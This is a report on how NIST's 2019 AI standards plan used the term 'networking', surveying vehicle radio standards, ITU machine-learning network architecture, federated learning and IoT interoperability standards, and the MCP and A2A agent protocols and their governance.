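# Networking Standards for AI Systems in NIST's 2019 Standards Plan

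## What did the 2019 plan say about networking, and what did it mean?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. On 9 August 2019, it submitted a plan for how federal agencies should take part in writing technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). The plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), listed nine areas of focus: terminology and concepts, data and knowledge, people's interaction with AI, metrics, methods for testing performance and reporting the results, safety, risk management, trustworthiness, and networking. Most of these names are fairly clear, but NIST never defined "networking", which could refer to the links between machines, the running of a telephone or data network, or the way one piece of AI software passes work to another.

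### Where the plan came from

On 11 February 2019, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859 on maintaining American leadership in AI. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 180 days to issue a plan for federal work on AI standards and related tools. NIST is a non-regulatory agency, so it cannot require companies to follow a standard.

NIST does not write most of the standards that American industry uses. Under the definition that NIST took from the international standards bodies, a technical standard is a document that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. In the United States, private organisations produce most of these documents, and companies adopt them voluntarily unless a regulation or contract requires them to. Federal agencies send experts and requirements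 to the committees, then cite the finished standards in their rules and purchases. A federal plan for AI standards is therefore largely advice to officials about which outside work deserves their time. NIST did not promise to write a networking standard when it named networking as an area of focus.

The nine areas came from a quick consultation. NIST asked for information on 1 May and received 97 comments, held a workshop for more than 400 people on 30 May, and released a draft on 2 July with comments due by 19 July. NIST's *Public Comments* (2019) has 43 entries on the draft. The agency based its survey of existing standards on all this input, so "networking" may have begun as a heading for grouping suggestions rather than as a worked-out concept.

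### One row, two marks and a footnote

NIST's table on the status of AI standardisation marks networking as both "available" and "being developed". Seven of the other eight areas also have both marks, and only trustworthiness has just one, so the marks barely distinguish networking from the other areas.

The labels in the plan's table mean less than they suggest. According to NIST's footnotes, "available" means that a standards body has approved some standards, which may be revised as people test and use them. "Being developed" can mean either that a committee is still working on a needed standard or that nobody has started one. In a note under the table, NIST added that efforts had recently begun in all nine areas, but it named no networking project.

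A standard could count as available even if it was not written for AI. In its comments on the draft, Microsoft (2019) asked NIST to recognise that many existing standards, such as those for data formats, transfer protocols, cybersecurity, privacy and cloud services, apply to AI although they were written for other technologies. (A protocol is an agreed set of message formats and steps by which two systems communicate.) Microsoft understood the "available" column as a record of such standards. A passage in the final plan follows this comment closely and still includes transfer protocols among its examples. NIST had used similar language when it announced the draft, saying that "related IT standards" were available in several of the categories and that every category needed more (quoted in infoDOCKET's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2019).

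Another commenter, Daniel Clouse (2019), thought the column label itself was a mistake. He warned that a star under "available" could give readers the false impression that further work was a low priority or even unnecessary. He suggested replacing the word with "analogous", "related", "comparable" or "parallel". In the final plan, NIST kept the label but added the two explanatory footnotes. Clouse's worry applies well to networking because the internet has had working protocols for decades. A reader who sees the star could easily conclude that no more work is needed, even though nobody has asked whether those protocols cover what AI systems in particular need.

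NIST's one opinion about networking was that it was among the categories "more primed for standards development than others", along with terminology, data, human interaction, metrics, performance testing and standards for particular industries. It judged that safety, risk management and parts of trustworthiness were still at a formative stage and needed research first. NIST explained what common vocabularies and standards for human interaction and performance testing would achieve, but not what networking standards would. The closest NIST came to giving a reason for including networking was a remark elsewhere in the plan that "communications" already had well-established standards in widespread use.

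In a footnote to the word "networking", NIST gave a single example, the IEEE 1609.0 guide to the architecture of Wireless Access in Vehicular Environments (WAVE), published by the engineers' association IEEE. WAVE is a family of standards for radio messages between vehicles and roadside equipment. NIST cited the document as a 2013 "Draft Guide", which is a little odd next to a column for approved standards.

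### The footnote arrived late

In the draft of *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), dated 2 July, NIST already judged networking "more primed", but the networking row had no footnote. NIST had decided the area was ready for standards before it attached any example of one, and it added the example at some point in the five and a half weeks before the final version.

It is unclear who suggested WAVE. IEEE did not mention the 1609 family in its comments on the draft, though it is the obvious candidate. Those comments reported seven newly approved projects, on subjects such as human augmentation and the verification of autonomous systems (IEEE, 2019). The long list of AI projects that IEEE's American arm sent NIST in May also omits 1609, though it includes a guide to federated learning, which means training one model across several sites that keep their own data (IEEE-USA, 2019). D. Ponikvar (2019),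 a reviewer at the Department of Homeland Security, went through the draft line by line and asked for "data formats" in the footnote on data and dividing lines between the table's cells, but raised nothing about networking. The suggestion could have come from another of the 43 commenters, from a federal agency or from NIST's own staff.

The plan contains one hint about how a guide to vehicle radio may have become its networking example. In an appendix on existing standards work, NIST referred readers to a Department of Transportation report on automated vehicles, which lists voluntary standards by function. One function is "Protocols (Communications)", where such a guide would fit. Somebody looking for a quick example of networking for AI might well have thought of cars, though this is a guess.

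### What NIST filed under other headings

What NIST put elsewhere in the final plan makes the boundaries of "networking" a little clearer. It includes many things that a reader might expect under "networking" because they help AI systems exchange something.

| Subject | Where NIST put it |
|---|---|
| Radio messages between vehicles and roadside equipment (WAVE) | Networking, as the only example |
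| Data exchange | Data |
| Ontologies, and the languages for writing them | Knowledge |
| File formats for trained models (ONNX and NNEF) | Appendix on tools, under open-source software |
| Federated learning (IEEE P3652.1) | Appendix on standards, under IEEE |
| Machine learning for future networks | Appendix on standards, under the International Telecommunication Union |

An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a field and how they relate, so that terms like "patient" or "invoice" have the same meaning in every program that uses it. NIST classed ontologies as knowledge standards and gave the Web Ontology Language as an example. ONNX and NNEF are common file formats that let a developer train a neural network in one software framework and run it in another without rebuilding it.

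In its *Response to Draft "Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards"* (2019), the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of more than 65 technology companies, asked NIST to add ONNX to the appendix on standards. NIST left ONNX among the tools and added two other software projects from the same list of suggestions, CaffeOnSpark and H2O.ai, also as tools.

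This doesn't prove that NIST meant to exclude such things from networking. NIST warned that the areas in its table were "not mutually exclusive", and it sorted the appendix on standards by organisation without indicating which area each entry belonged to. Still, every kind of exchange that had an obvious place in the plan fell under an area other than networking.

In the plan's recommendations, NIST called for better coordination among federal agencies, research on trustworthiness, partnerships with the private sector, and engagement abroad, but it recommended no action specific to networking. The closest recommendation is a general one, to make maximum use of existing standards that industry has already adopted widely. This makes sense because the research money was meant for areas that lacked a technical basis, and NIST had counted networking among those that were ready. NIST also had a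 policy of not giving priority to any particular standards body. An official who wanted to work on AI networking in late 2019 had one footnote to start from, along with the plan's general advice to survey existing standards, use them if they are suitable, and otherwise join the standards committees.

### Three ways to read the word

The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) asked NIST for an appendix naming the standards bodies and specific standards behind every cell of the table. That list would have shown what the two networking marks stood for. NIST did not supply it, so readers have to infer the marks' meaning from a few passages in the plan and the comments NIST had received.

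The best-supported reading is that the plan meant **links between devices that carry AI**. Its only networking example concerns radio links between vehicles and roadside equipment, and NIST named "unmanned vehicle systems" among its examples of AI. The remark about well-established communications standards and the passage on transfer protocols also support this reading. It would also explain why NIST found the area ready for standardisation and asked for no research on it.

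The comments NIST received in the spring suggest a broader meaning, in which "networking" covers any ordinary network standard that an AI system relies on. Intel (2019) argued that machine learning owed its recent success partly to better networks, and that AI developers could adopt, adapt or extend the many existing international standards for such foundations, including those for telecommunications. AT&T (2019) pointed to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's protocols, and expected its work on connected devices to be relevant to AI standards.

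This reading arguably leaves almost nothing specific to AI in the category, since WAVE would carry the same messages if a person were driving. That is a somewhat fair criticism of the plan, but it counts less against the reading, because NIST wrote that AI standards include both those specific to AI and "standards for parts of an AI-driven system", and a radio link is such a part. The bigger problem is that the reading rests on one late footnote, which begins "for example", and a few sentences about communications in general. The reading is probably right, but the footnote does not show how much NIST meant "networking" to cover.

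Telecommunications companies had told NIST about a standards problem with AI that runs networks. In ATIS (2019), the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions described uses of AI to detect faults, manage traffic and let a network repair itself. Each of these is a control loop, in which software observes the network, changes a setting, observes the result and adjusts again. ATIS expected several loops to run on the same network at different speeds, and warned that they could make it unstable. Suppose one loop moves traffic away from a busy link every few seconds while a slower one assigns capacity according to where the traffic has been. The slower loop may keep assigning capacity to links that the faster one has just emptied, which can trigger the faster loop again. ATIS wanted engineers to design the loops with the whole network in mind and to be careful with autonomous actions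 wherever reliability matters.

AT&T named two more groups working on AI in telecommunications, the O-RAN Alliance and the mobile-phone standards partnership 3GPP, so NIST had heard the case for this meaning. The final plan clearly reflects it in only one place, the entry for an International Telecommunication Union group that studied machine learning for future networks. NIST described that group as "investigating possible standardization work". Work at that stage could hardly justify marking networking standards as "available" or listing networking among the areas most ready for standards. AT&T also presented these efforts as relevant to one industry, and NIST listed standards for particular industries separately when it described what was ready. NIST may have partly had AI that runs networks in mind when it marked networking standards as "being developed", but nothing in the plan shows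 that this was the main meaning of "networking".

Several commenters wanted NIST to address exchange between AI components, which they usually called interoperability, the ability of systems from different makers to exchange information and use what they receive. Jamie Ferguson (2019), commenting for the health-care company Kaiser Permanente, asked for three new rows in the table: usability, interoperability, and accuracy and reliability. The final plan mentions usability in the footnote on human interaction and includes accuracy and reliability under trustworthiness, but it gives interoperability neither a row nor a footnote. Microsoft also told NIST that standards work should go beyond trustworthiness, because "interop objectives" would matter too.

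ITI made the most telling comment, because it dealt directly with the networking row. It wrote that the draft listed data exchange and networking, but that these "don't clearly articulate the need for standards focused on Interoperability", and it asked for a separate row. ITI is a trade association whose members build network equipment and software, yet it was not confident that "networking" included interoperability. NIST could have answered by stating that it did, but the final row has the example of vehicle radio and no such statement.

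The boldest proposal came from inside the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. In comments sent by Day, Ashlock, Bowmaster and others there, Philip Ashlock compared AI to the internet, where open standards join many private services into what feels to the user like one. Ashlock suggested that the government might take a leading role in "interconnection protocols" between general AI systems and specialised ones. One example was a "chatbot router", in which a general assistant passes a person's request to whichever specialist in an open marketplace can handle it. Protocols for AI agents now do something close to this. NIST evidently read these comments, since the final plan's duties for a proposed standards coordinator include a phrase from the comment just before Ashlock's, "specific horizontal or vertical areas for prioritization". However, the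 plan includes nothing on interconnection protocols.

Of the three readings, "communication among distributed AI components" has the weakest support in the plan, though it has some. NIST observed that systems using AI are "generally systems of systems" and that standards should take this into account. The plan's appendix includes the guide to federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together, and an entry for the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI that mentions an "interoperable framework for AI systems". But NIST did not connect any of these to networking. It put the exchange of data, vocabularies and models under other headings, and it passed over two requests to name interoperability as an area. The phrase may reasonably describe what an AI networking standard ought to cover, but it is an interpretation.

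## Which networking standards did IEEE, ITU and ISO/IEC produce?

By 2019, there was some standards work on each of the three meanings of "networking". IEEE had published its WAVE family of standards for vehicle radio, a group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) was working on machine learning inside telephone networks, and IEEE and the joint committees of ISO and IEC had projects on exchange between components. Some of this work is specific to AI, but those documents mostly name the parts of a system and their jobs, without specifying the exact messages the parts send each other.

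### One message from a braking car

If two cars on a motorway have WAVE radios, the one in front can warn the other directly when it brakes hard, even if a lorry between them hides its brake lights. Iteris, a transport engineering company, puts the range of such messages at about 300 metres, which a car travelling at 108 km/h covers in ten seconds.

The warning starts as a "basic safety message". SAE International, the vehicle engineers' association, defined its layout in the standard SAE J2735, so the content is not IEEE's work. The message gives the car's position, speed, heading, acceleration, brake status and size. A car normally broadcasts one ten times a second, whether or not anything is wrong. A car travelling at 30 metres a second moves three metres between messages.

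Next, the car signs the message under IEEE 1609.2. It uses a secret key to calculate a digital signature from the contents, and attaches a certificate showing that the key belongs to an authorised device. The receiving car can then check that an authorised device sent the message and that nobody has altered it. The car does not encrypt the message, because every car nearby has to read it. A valid signature does not prove that the contents are true, because a car with a faulty position sensor will still sign the wrong position.

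IEEE 1609.3 covers the network layer, which labels the message for delivery. Internet packets contain addresses that let them cross many networks, but a brake warning only has to travel one hop, to any receiver in range. The standard therefore defines the WAVE Short Message Protocol, which uses a short header that mainly identifies the application the message is for. It also allows internet protocols for services that need them.

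The message then goes out over a variant of Wi-Fi. A laptop has to join a Wi-Fi network before it can send anything, but two passing cars may not have time for that, so WAVE radios skip that step. IEEE 1609.4, another standard in the family, specifies how a device uses several radio channels.

The car behind the lorry goes through the same steps in reverse. Its radio picks up the signal, the network layer passes the message to the safety application, and the car checks the signature. The application then compares the other car's position and speed with its own and decides whether to warn the driver. AI might be used only in that decision, which the 1609 standards don't cover.

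The guide in NIST's footnote, IEEE 1609.0, describes how these parts work together. IEEE (2019) published a new edition the same year as the plan. The IEEE 1609 family also includes standards for electronic payments and identifiers.

### A new radio under the same message

The United States is now phasing out the radio part of this chain. In 1999, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio spectrum, set aside 75 megahertz around 5.9 GHz for vehicle communications. The service that used it, called dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), ran on WAVE radios. In November 2020, the FCC gave the lower 45 megahertz to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi and kept the upper 30 for vehicles, which would have to switch to cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X) technology.

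The FCC restated its reasons in *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024), saying that the services planned for the band had not materialised in 20 years, that other technologies could provide or already provided the safety features, and that Wi-Fi would benefit from the extra spectrum. Two transport associations challenged the loss of the lower 45 megahertz in court, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC in 2022.

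Although the "C" in C-V2X stands for "cellular", cars using it in the 5.9 GHz band send messages directly to each other and to roadside equipment, without a phone mast. The radio design comes from the 3GPP partnership and replaces the Wi-Fi variant. Most of the layers above the radio stay the same, according to a catalogue entry from the Florida Department of Transportation (2025).

| Step | Older service (DSRC) | Cellular-based service (C-V2X) |
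|---|---|---|
| Message content | SAE J2735 | SAE J2735 |
| Digital signature | IEEE 1609.2 | IEEE 1609.2 |
| Network layer | IEEE 1609.3 | IEEE 1609.3 |
| Use of radio channels | IEEE 1609.4 | 3GPP and SAE specifications |
| Radio | IEEE 802.11 (Wi-Fi family) | 3GPP Release 14 |

The signature and the network layer of IEEE 1609 survive. IEEE approved the 2020 edition of 1609.3 on 4 December that year, two weeks after the FCC released its decision. The multi-channel standard is less likely to be used on American roads, because IEEE (2010) limited its scope to connections between devices with 802.11 radios.

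Keeping the upper layers doesn't make old and new cars compatible. A C-V2X car and a DSRC car may use identical message content and the same kind of signature, but neither radio can receive the other's signal. The new service could also have compatibility problems of its own. The chip maker Autotalks told the FCC that 3GPP's Releases 14, 15 and 16 do not interoperate, and wanted the rules to name specific releases. T-Mobile replied that naming releases would freeze the technology and soon make the rules outdated. The FCC set limits on power and interference but named no releases, and said it expected industry to make all equipment work together regardless of manufacturer. That may work, but the rules don't cover what happens if industry fails to agree.

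The smaller band matters more for AI than the choice of radio. The Institute of Transportation Engineers warned the FCC that, with only 30 megahertz, some advanced uses "will likely be lost". It named messages for collective perception, in which a car sends others what its sensors have detected, and for coordinating manoeuvres. Of all the vehicle messages, these come closest to communication between AI systems, since one car's perception software would supply data to another's. Carmakers' groups asked for another 40 megahertz. The FCC answered that 30 was enough for basic safety services, which doesn't really contradict the engineers, since their warning was about advanced uses.

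The old DSRC service ends on 14 December 2026, under the transition instructions in *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025). On that date, the FCC's bureaus will remove every remaining roadside unit from its licence. The FCC has been more flexible about units inside vehicles. Utah's transportation department had pointed out that nobody could switch its units off remotely, and the FCC expects the few that remain to cause little interference.

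Not much equipment has to change over. The FCC counted 124 active licensees in February 2025 and called deployment over two decades "extremely sparse". In August 2025, the Florida department's catalogue rated the replacement combination as possibly viable for pilots, but in need of more work on interoperability, management and security before full-scale deployment. NIST's one example of an "available" networking standard was therefore finished but little used.

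### Machine learning inside the telephone network

ITU's work concerns AI that runs a network. In January 2019, its focus group on machine learning for future networks published *Unified architecture for machine learning in 5G and future networks*. ITU approved the same design in June 2019 as Recommendation Y.3172 ("Recommendation" is ITU's word for a standard). NIST's plan, published less than two months later, still described the group as investigating possible work. So at least one standard for AI that runs networks existed when NIST marked networking as "available", though the plan's description of the group suggests that NIST did not know about it.

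The design splits any use of machine learning in a network into a pipeline of seven stages. One of the focus group's examples is the prediction of where users will move and how much data they will need:

1. The source supplies data. Base stations have radio measurements that show which direction a phone is in, and another part of the network has records of data use.
2. The collector gathers the data, and can also instruct the source what to measure.
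3. The pre-processor cleans and combines the data into a form that the model can use.
4. The model makes the prediction, for instance that a crowd leaving a stadium will soon overload the base stations along one road.
5. The policy stage applies the operator's own rules before anything happens, such as a rule that major upgrades take place only at night or when traffic is low.
6. The distributor works out which parts of the network need the result and sends it to them.
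7. The sink acts on it. A base station might reserve capacity, or a phone might change how often it takes measurements.

These stages can run in different places. In the focus group's version of the example, the source is in equipment near the antenna, the collector and pre-processor are in a more central unit, and the model is in the core of the network. Where each stage runs depends on how much computing power is available and how quickly the prediction is needed. If it is needed within milliseconds, a round trip to a distant data centre takes too long.

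Y.3172 describes an orchestrator, management software that places, connects and monitors the stages. If a model performs badly, the orchestrator selects another. The network operator only has to describe the desired use and its limits in what the focus group called an "intent", which the orchestrator translates into a set-up for the particular network. The same intent could in principle work on networks built with different technology.

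The other main component is the sandbox, a separate environment where an operator can train and test models and study their effects before using them on live traffic. It can use data from the real network or from a simulator. The sandbox partly addresses ATIS's concern about competing control loops, because an operator could run two loops together there and watch for problems. The result would depend on how closely the simulator resembled the real network.

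Y.3172 is clearly specific to AI, but it does not by itself make two companies' products work together. Its stages are logical roles, and ITU's focus group left the actual interfaces between them to be defined separately for each technology, perhaps by extending those that 3GPP had already defined. One supplier's collector and another's model could therefore both fit the design and still be unable to exchange data. The focus group also listed a common language for describing machine-learning uses as a subject for further study.

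The later Recommendations fill in parts of the design:

- Y.3174, *Framework for data handling to enable machine learning in future networks* (2020), covers how to collect, process and output data.
- Y.3179, *Architectural framework for machine learning model serving in future networks including IMT-2020* (2021), deals with optimising a trained model and putting it to work. (IMT-2020 is ITU's name for 5G.)
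- Y.3181, *Architectural framework for Machine Learning Sandbox in future networks including IMT-2020* (2022), expands the sandbox and adds programming interfaces, along with diagrams of the order in which components call each other.
- Y.3187, *Architectural framework for machine learning function orchestrator in future networks including IMT-2020* (2024), does something similar for the orchestrator, including its handling of control loops.

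Over five years, ITU's work moved steadily from describing components towards defining the calls between them. Y.3172 is still in force in 2026, and ITU's Study Group 13 maintains it. Operators can use it as a shared vocabulary when they write requirements for suppliers, but they still have to look to bodies such as 3GPP for the exact messages.

### Averaging a model across two sites

The federated learning project that NIST had listed became IEEE 3652.1-2020, a guide to the architecture and application of federated machine learning. The guide is specific to AI, and it comes closest of the four pieces of work to communication among AI components, because sites in federated learning exchange parts of a model.

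Suppose two hospitals want to train one model to predict which patients will need to return, but neither may hand over its records. A coordinating server sends both hospitals the same starting model. Each hospital trains the model on its own records, which changes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions). The hospitals send their new parameters back to the server, which averages them and returns the result for another round.

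Hospitals with more records usually get more weight. Say the first has 100 records and arrives at a value of 0.2 for some parameter, while the second has 300 records and arrives at 0.6. The server calculates:

(100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.6) ÷ (100 + 300) = (20 + 180) ÷ 400 = 0.5

A plain average would have been 0.4. The weighted figure is closer to the second hospital's value because that hospital has three-quarters of the records. A real model may have millions of parameters or more, and the server does the same calculation for each. The patient records never leave the hospitals, but an attacker can sometimes reconstruct details of the training data from the updates.

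The averaging works because both hospitals record the same kinds of facts about different patients, which is called horizontal federated learning. In vertical federated learning, two organisations hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and a shop might about their shared customers. They have no common set of parameters to average, so they typically match up the customers and exchange intermediate results instead. A third category, federated transfer learning, is for sites with little overlap in either people or facts.

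The guide defines these categories, describes participants' roles, and explains how to assess a federated system's performance, privacy and security. It doesn't specify message formats. In the example, it doesn't define how a hospital labels the parameter whose value is 0.6, how many digits the hospital sends, or what the server should do if an update arrives late. The software handles these details when two hospitals use the same product, but somebody has to write a translation between products from different makers.

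This is partly because of the type of document it is. IEEE guides offer suggestions, while IEEE standards contain requirements. Both normally stay active for ten years, so the 2020 edition should remain active until 2030 unless IEEE revises or withdraws it sooner.

### Interoperability at ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC did the most careful work on what "interoperability" means, but for connected devices in general. Their series ISO/IEC 21823 comes from SC 41, the joint subcommittee on the Internet of Things. The first part, published in 2019, divides interoperability into five kinds. A thermostat that sends a reading to a heating controller from another maker shows the differences:

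| Kind | What has to go right |
|---|---|
| Transport | The data reaches the controller |
| Syntactic | The controller can read the format and find the number 21 |
| Semantic | Both devices take 21 to mean the room's temperature in degrees Celsius |
| Behavioural | The controller responds to the reading as the thermostat's maker expected |
| Policy | The law and both owners' rules allow the exchange |

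Further parts followed on transport (2020), semantic (2021) and syntactic interoperability (2022). As of 2026, the series is still general and applies whether or not any of the devices uses AI. But the five kinds of interoperability are useful for AI because they show where a common protocol stops helping. Two AI systems could exchange correctly formatted messages and still fail at the semantic level, if they defined "urgent" differently, or at the behavioural level, if one treated the other's suggestion as an order.

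In its first years, SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, worked mainly on subjects other than communication between AI systems. Its major publications include ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), a vocabulary; ISO/IEC 23053 (2022), a framework for systems that use machine learning; and ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. It also produced standards on risk management and data quality. The vocabulary defines an "AI agent" as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve goals, but none of these documents defines a message that one AI system could send another. The omission is understandable because other ISO/IEC subcommittees already handled telecommunications, cloud computing and connected devices, and there was little demand for AI systems to communicate with unfamiliar systems until agents became common.

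Within ISO and IEC, the group behind the MPEG video standards came closest to a shared format for transmitting models. ISO/IEC 15938-17, first published in 2022, defines a way to compress a trained neural network, and its 2024 edition extends this to updates to such a network. This could in principle fill part of the gap in IEEE's federated learning guide, but the standard covers only how to encode the parameters, so participants would still have to agree on who sends what and when.

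### Links between chips

"Networking" in AI now often means the links between the thousands of chips that train a large model together, which NIST's plan did not discuss. The chips must repeatedly exchange results, and one delayed message can hold up all of them. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which chip makers, network suppliers and cloud companies formed in 2023, published its first specification for such links in June 2025. The specification builds on the physical connections of IEEE 802.3, the ordinary Ethernet standard, and adds a new transport protocol designed for AI that spreads traffic over many paths at once and recovers quickly from lost packets.

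## How do AI agents communicate now, and who sets the rules?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools to complete a task. The two main open protocols for agents are now the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an AI application to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent hand a task to another. Together they can do roughly what Philip Ashlock suggested to NIST in 2019, which was for a general assistant to pass each request to a suitable specialist.

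Companies want shared protocols mainly to avoid building a custom connection for every pair of systems. Connecting ten assistants to twenty specialist agents could take 10 × 20 = 200 custom connections. With a shared protocol, each of the thirty systems implements the protocol once.

### A tax question for a specialist

Suppose someone asks a general assistant how much sales tax they will pay on a $400 desk. The assistant has no tax data, so it asks a specialist agent that another company runs. The names and tax rate in this example are made up, but the steps follow version 1.0 of A2A and the MCP version dated 28 July 2026.

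The assistant first has to find out what the specialist can do. Under the A2A specification, every agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, skills, web address, supported protocol versions and the kind of credentials a caller needs. The card is usually at a fixed path on the agent's website. The skills are described mostly in plain text, such as "calculates US sales tax" with a few sample questions, and the assistant uses this text to decide whether the agent suits the job.

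The assistant then sends the question in a `SendMessage` request. The specialist opens a task and gives it an ID. It needs the desk's delivery address, so it sets the task's state to "input required" and attaches a question about the address. The assistant gets the answer from the user and sends it back under the same task ID.

These states are the main thing A2A adds to ordinary messages, because they let the assistant work out what to do next:

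| Kind of state | States | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Submitted, working | Wait, or try to cancel |
| Paused | Input required, authorisation required | Supply what is missing |
| Final | Completed, failed, cancelled, rejected | Use the result, or start a new task |

A ninth value covers tasks in an unknown state. Ghumare (2026) warns in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that a `SendMessage` request normally stays open until the task finishes or pauses, which suits a five-second answer but not a twenty-minute research job. For long jobs, the assistant can ask for an immediate reply and check the task periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or give the specialist an address for notifications.

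The specialist now uses MCP to look up the tax rate. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles in the protocol. The host is the application that runs the AI model, in this case the specialist's software. The server is a program that offers tools, such as a database of tax rates. The host creates a client for each server to handle the messages. The rate server receives only what the host sends it, so it can look up a town's rate without seeing the rest of the conversation.

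The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The model chooses a tool from this list, and the client calls it. In simplified form, the call looks like this:

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_sales_tax_rate",
            "arguments": {"town": "Springfield"}}}
```

A real call also includes an ID, the protocol version and some information about the client. The server replies:

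```json
{"result": {"structuredContent": {"rate_percent": 8},
            "isError": false}}
```

If the model had misspelled the town, the server could have set `isError` to true and explained the problem, so that the model could try again. With the right rate, the specialist calculates $400 × 0.08 = $32. It returns this as an "artifact", A2A's word for the output of a task:

```json
{"task": {"id": "tax-17",
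          "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
          "artifacts": [{"parts": [{"text": "Sales tax: $32"}]}]}}
```

The assistant never sees which tool the specialist used. A2A's designers wanted agents to work together without revealing their tools, memory or plans. Ghumare considers this the whole difference from MCP, where the caller chooses the tool and its inputs. Hiding these details lets companies cooperate without exposing their methods, but it also prevents the assistant from checking whether the $32 came from this year's rate or an old one.

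### Permission to use the tool

Anyone might be allowed to look up a tax rate, and MCP makes authorisation optional. For restricted servers on the web, the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) build on OAuth 2.1, a framework that lets people give an application limited access to an account without handing over their password:

1. The client sends a request without credentials. The server refuses, and tells the client where to find its authorisation server and usually which permissions to ask for.
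2. The client opens the authorisation server's page in the user's browser, and names the MCP server it wants to use.
3. The user approves, and the client receives an access token.
4. The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server checks that the token was meant for it and not for some other service.

The last check limits the damage a dishonest server can do. A server can't use a token meant for it to get into the user's tax records on another MCP server that follows the rules. MCP also forbids servers from passing a client's token to anyone else.

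A2A leaves the login method to each agent, which lists its requirements on its card. If the specialist needs more permission partway through a task, for example to open the user's past tax returns, it sets the task's state to "authorisation required", and the assistant can ask the user. If the assistant is itself working for another agent, it can pause its own task in the same way, so the request goes up the chain until it reaches someone who can approve it.

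How often a person is asked to approve a tool call depends on the application. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse one.

### From company projects to the Linux Foundation

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, in June. AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined as founding organisations, and in August IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A. In December 2025, the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), and Anthropic gave it MCP. A2A joined MCP there on 17 August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

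The foundation's governing board handles money, membership and the admission of projects, while each project's maintainers decide what goes into its protocol. Neither Anthropic nor Google therefore owns the rules, though companies that pay many of the engineers probably still have a lot of influence. The foundation had 247 member organisations by August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members, Gaining Major Financial Services Players* (2026).

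MCP is clearly in wide use. In its July release notes, Model Context Protocol (2026) counted almost half a billion downloads a month across its main development kits, but automated systems can download the same kit many times a day, so this doesn't show how many people use MCP. The same notes include a more concrete figure from Honeycomb, a software-monitoring company, which said that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service.

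The evidence for A2A is mostly a list of supporters. More than 150 organisations back it, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon support it on their cloud platforms. The best example of actual use is Huawei, which chose A2A to connect its phone assistant, Celia, with agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to Celia and other assistants this way, so that people can ask them to send a message or start a call. None of this evidence measures how often agents from different companies hand each other tasks.

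### What the formal bodies have under way

The most visible debate is at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). In March 2026, it held a session to review the many agent-communication efforts inside and outside the organisation. On 23 July, at a meeting in Vienna, engineers from companies including Nokia, Huawei, China Mobile, Alibaba and Cisco asked it to form a working group called Agent Communication Protocols, or agentproto.

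The engineers wanted to add a layer between MCP or A2A and the connections underneath. In one of their examples, a user tells an assistant to cancel the hotel for a business trip but keep the flight, while several agents at different companies are already working on the bookings. The cancellation has to reach the right agents, and it may have to overtake a large file transfer on the way. The engineers argued that ordinary web connections don't handle this well.

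The chairs then asked for a non-binding show of hands. The draft notes in the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record these results, among others:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should a working group form with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
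| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The support for the IETF is unsurprising, since the people voting had come to an IETF meeting. The last two rows show that more than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as offered to build anything from them.

The group had no charter at that point. Hayes reports in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support* that DAWN, a separate proposal on how agents find each other, didn't get a charter in Vienna either. Several technical drafts exist, including *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* by Zahed, Yao and colleagues (2026). Anybody can submit an Internet-Draft, so publication doesn't mean the IETF endorses it.

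W3C, which develops web standards, has an AI Agent Protocol Community Group. Community groups are open to everyone, and their reports are not W3C standards. The group's mailing-list archive, W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by subject* (2025), includes a summary of a meeting on 5 November.

IEEE is developing a standard, P3394, for an interface for agents built on large language models. In 2002, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which later became an IEEE committee, finished a standard language for messages between software agents. Each message is labeled with its purpose, such as "request" or "inform", and can include a reference to the ontology that defines its terms. Researchers used the language, but it never became common in commercial software.

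The published ITU and SC 42 standards don't do what A2A does, because the ITU standards cover machine learning inside a single operator's network and SC 42's main publications don't define messages between AI systems. At the Vienna session, Arnaud Taddei urged the IETF to use ITU's work and not to redefine identity and meaning where others were already working on them.

### What a valid message leaves open

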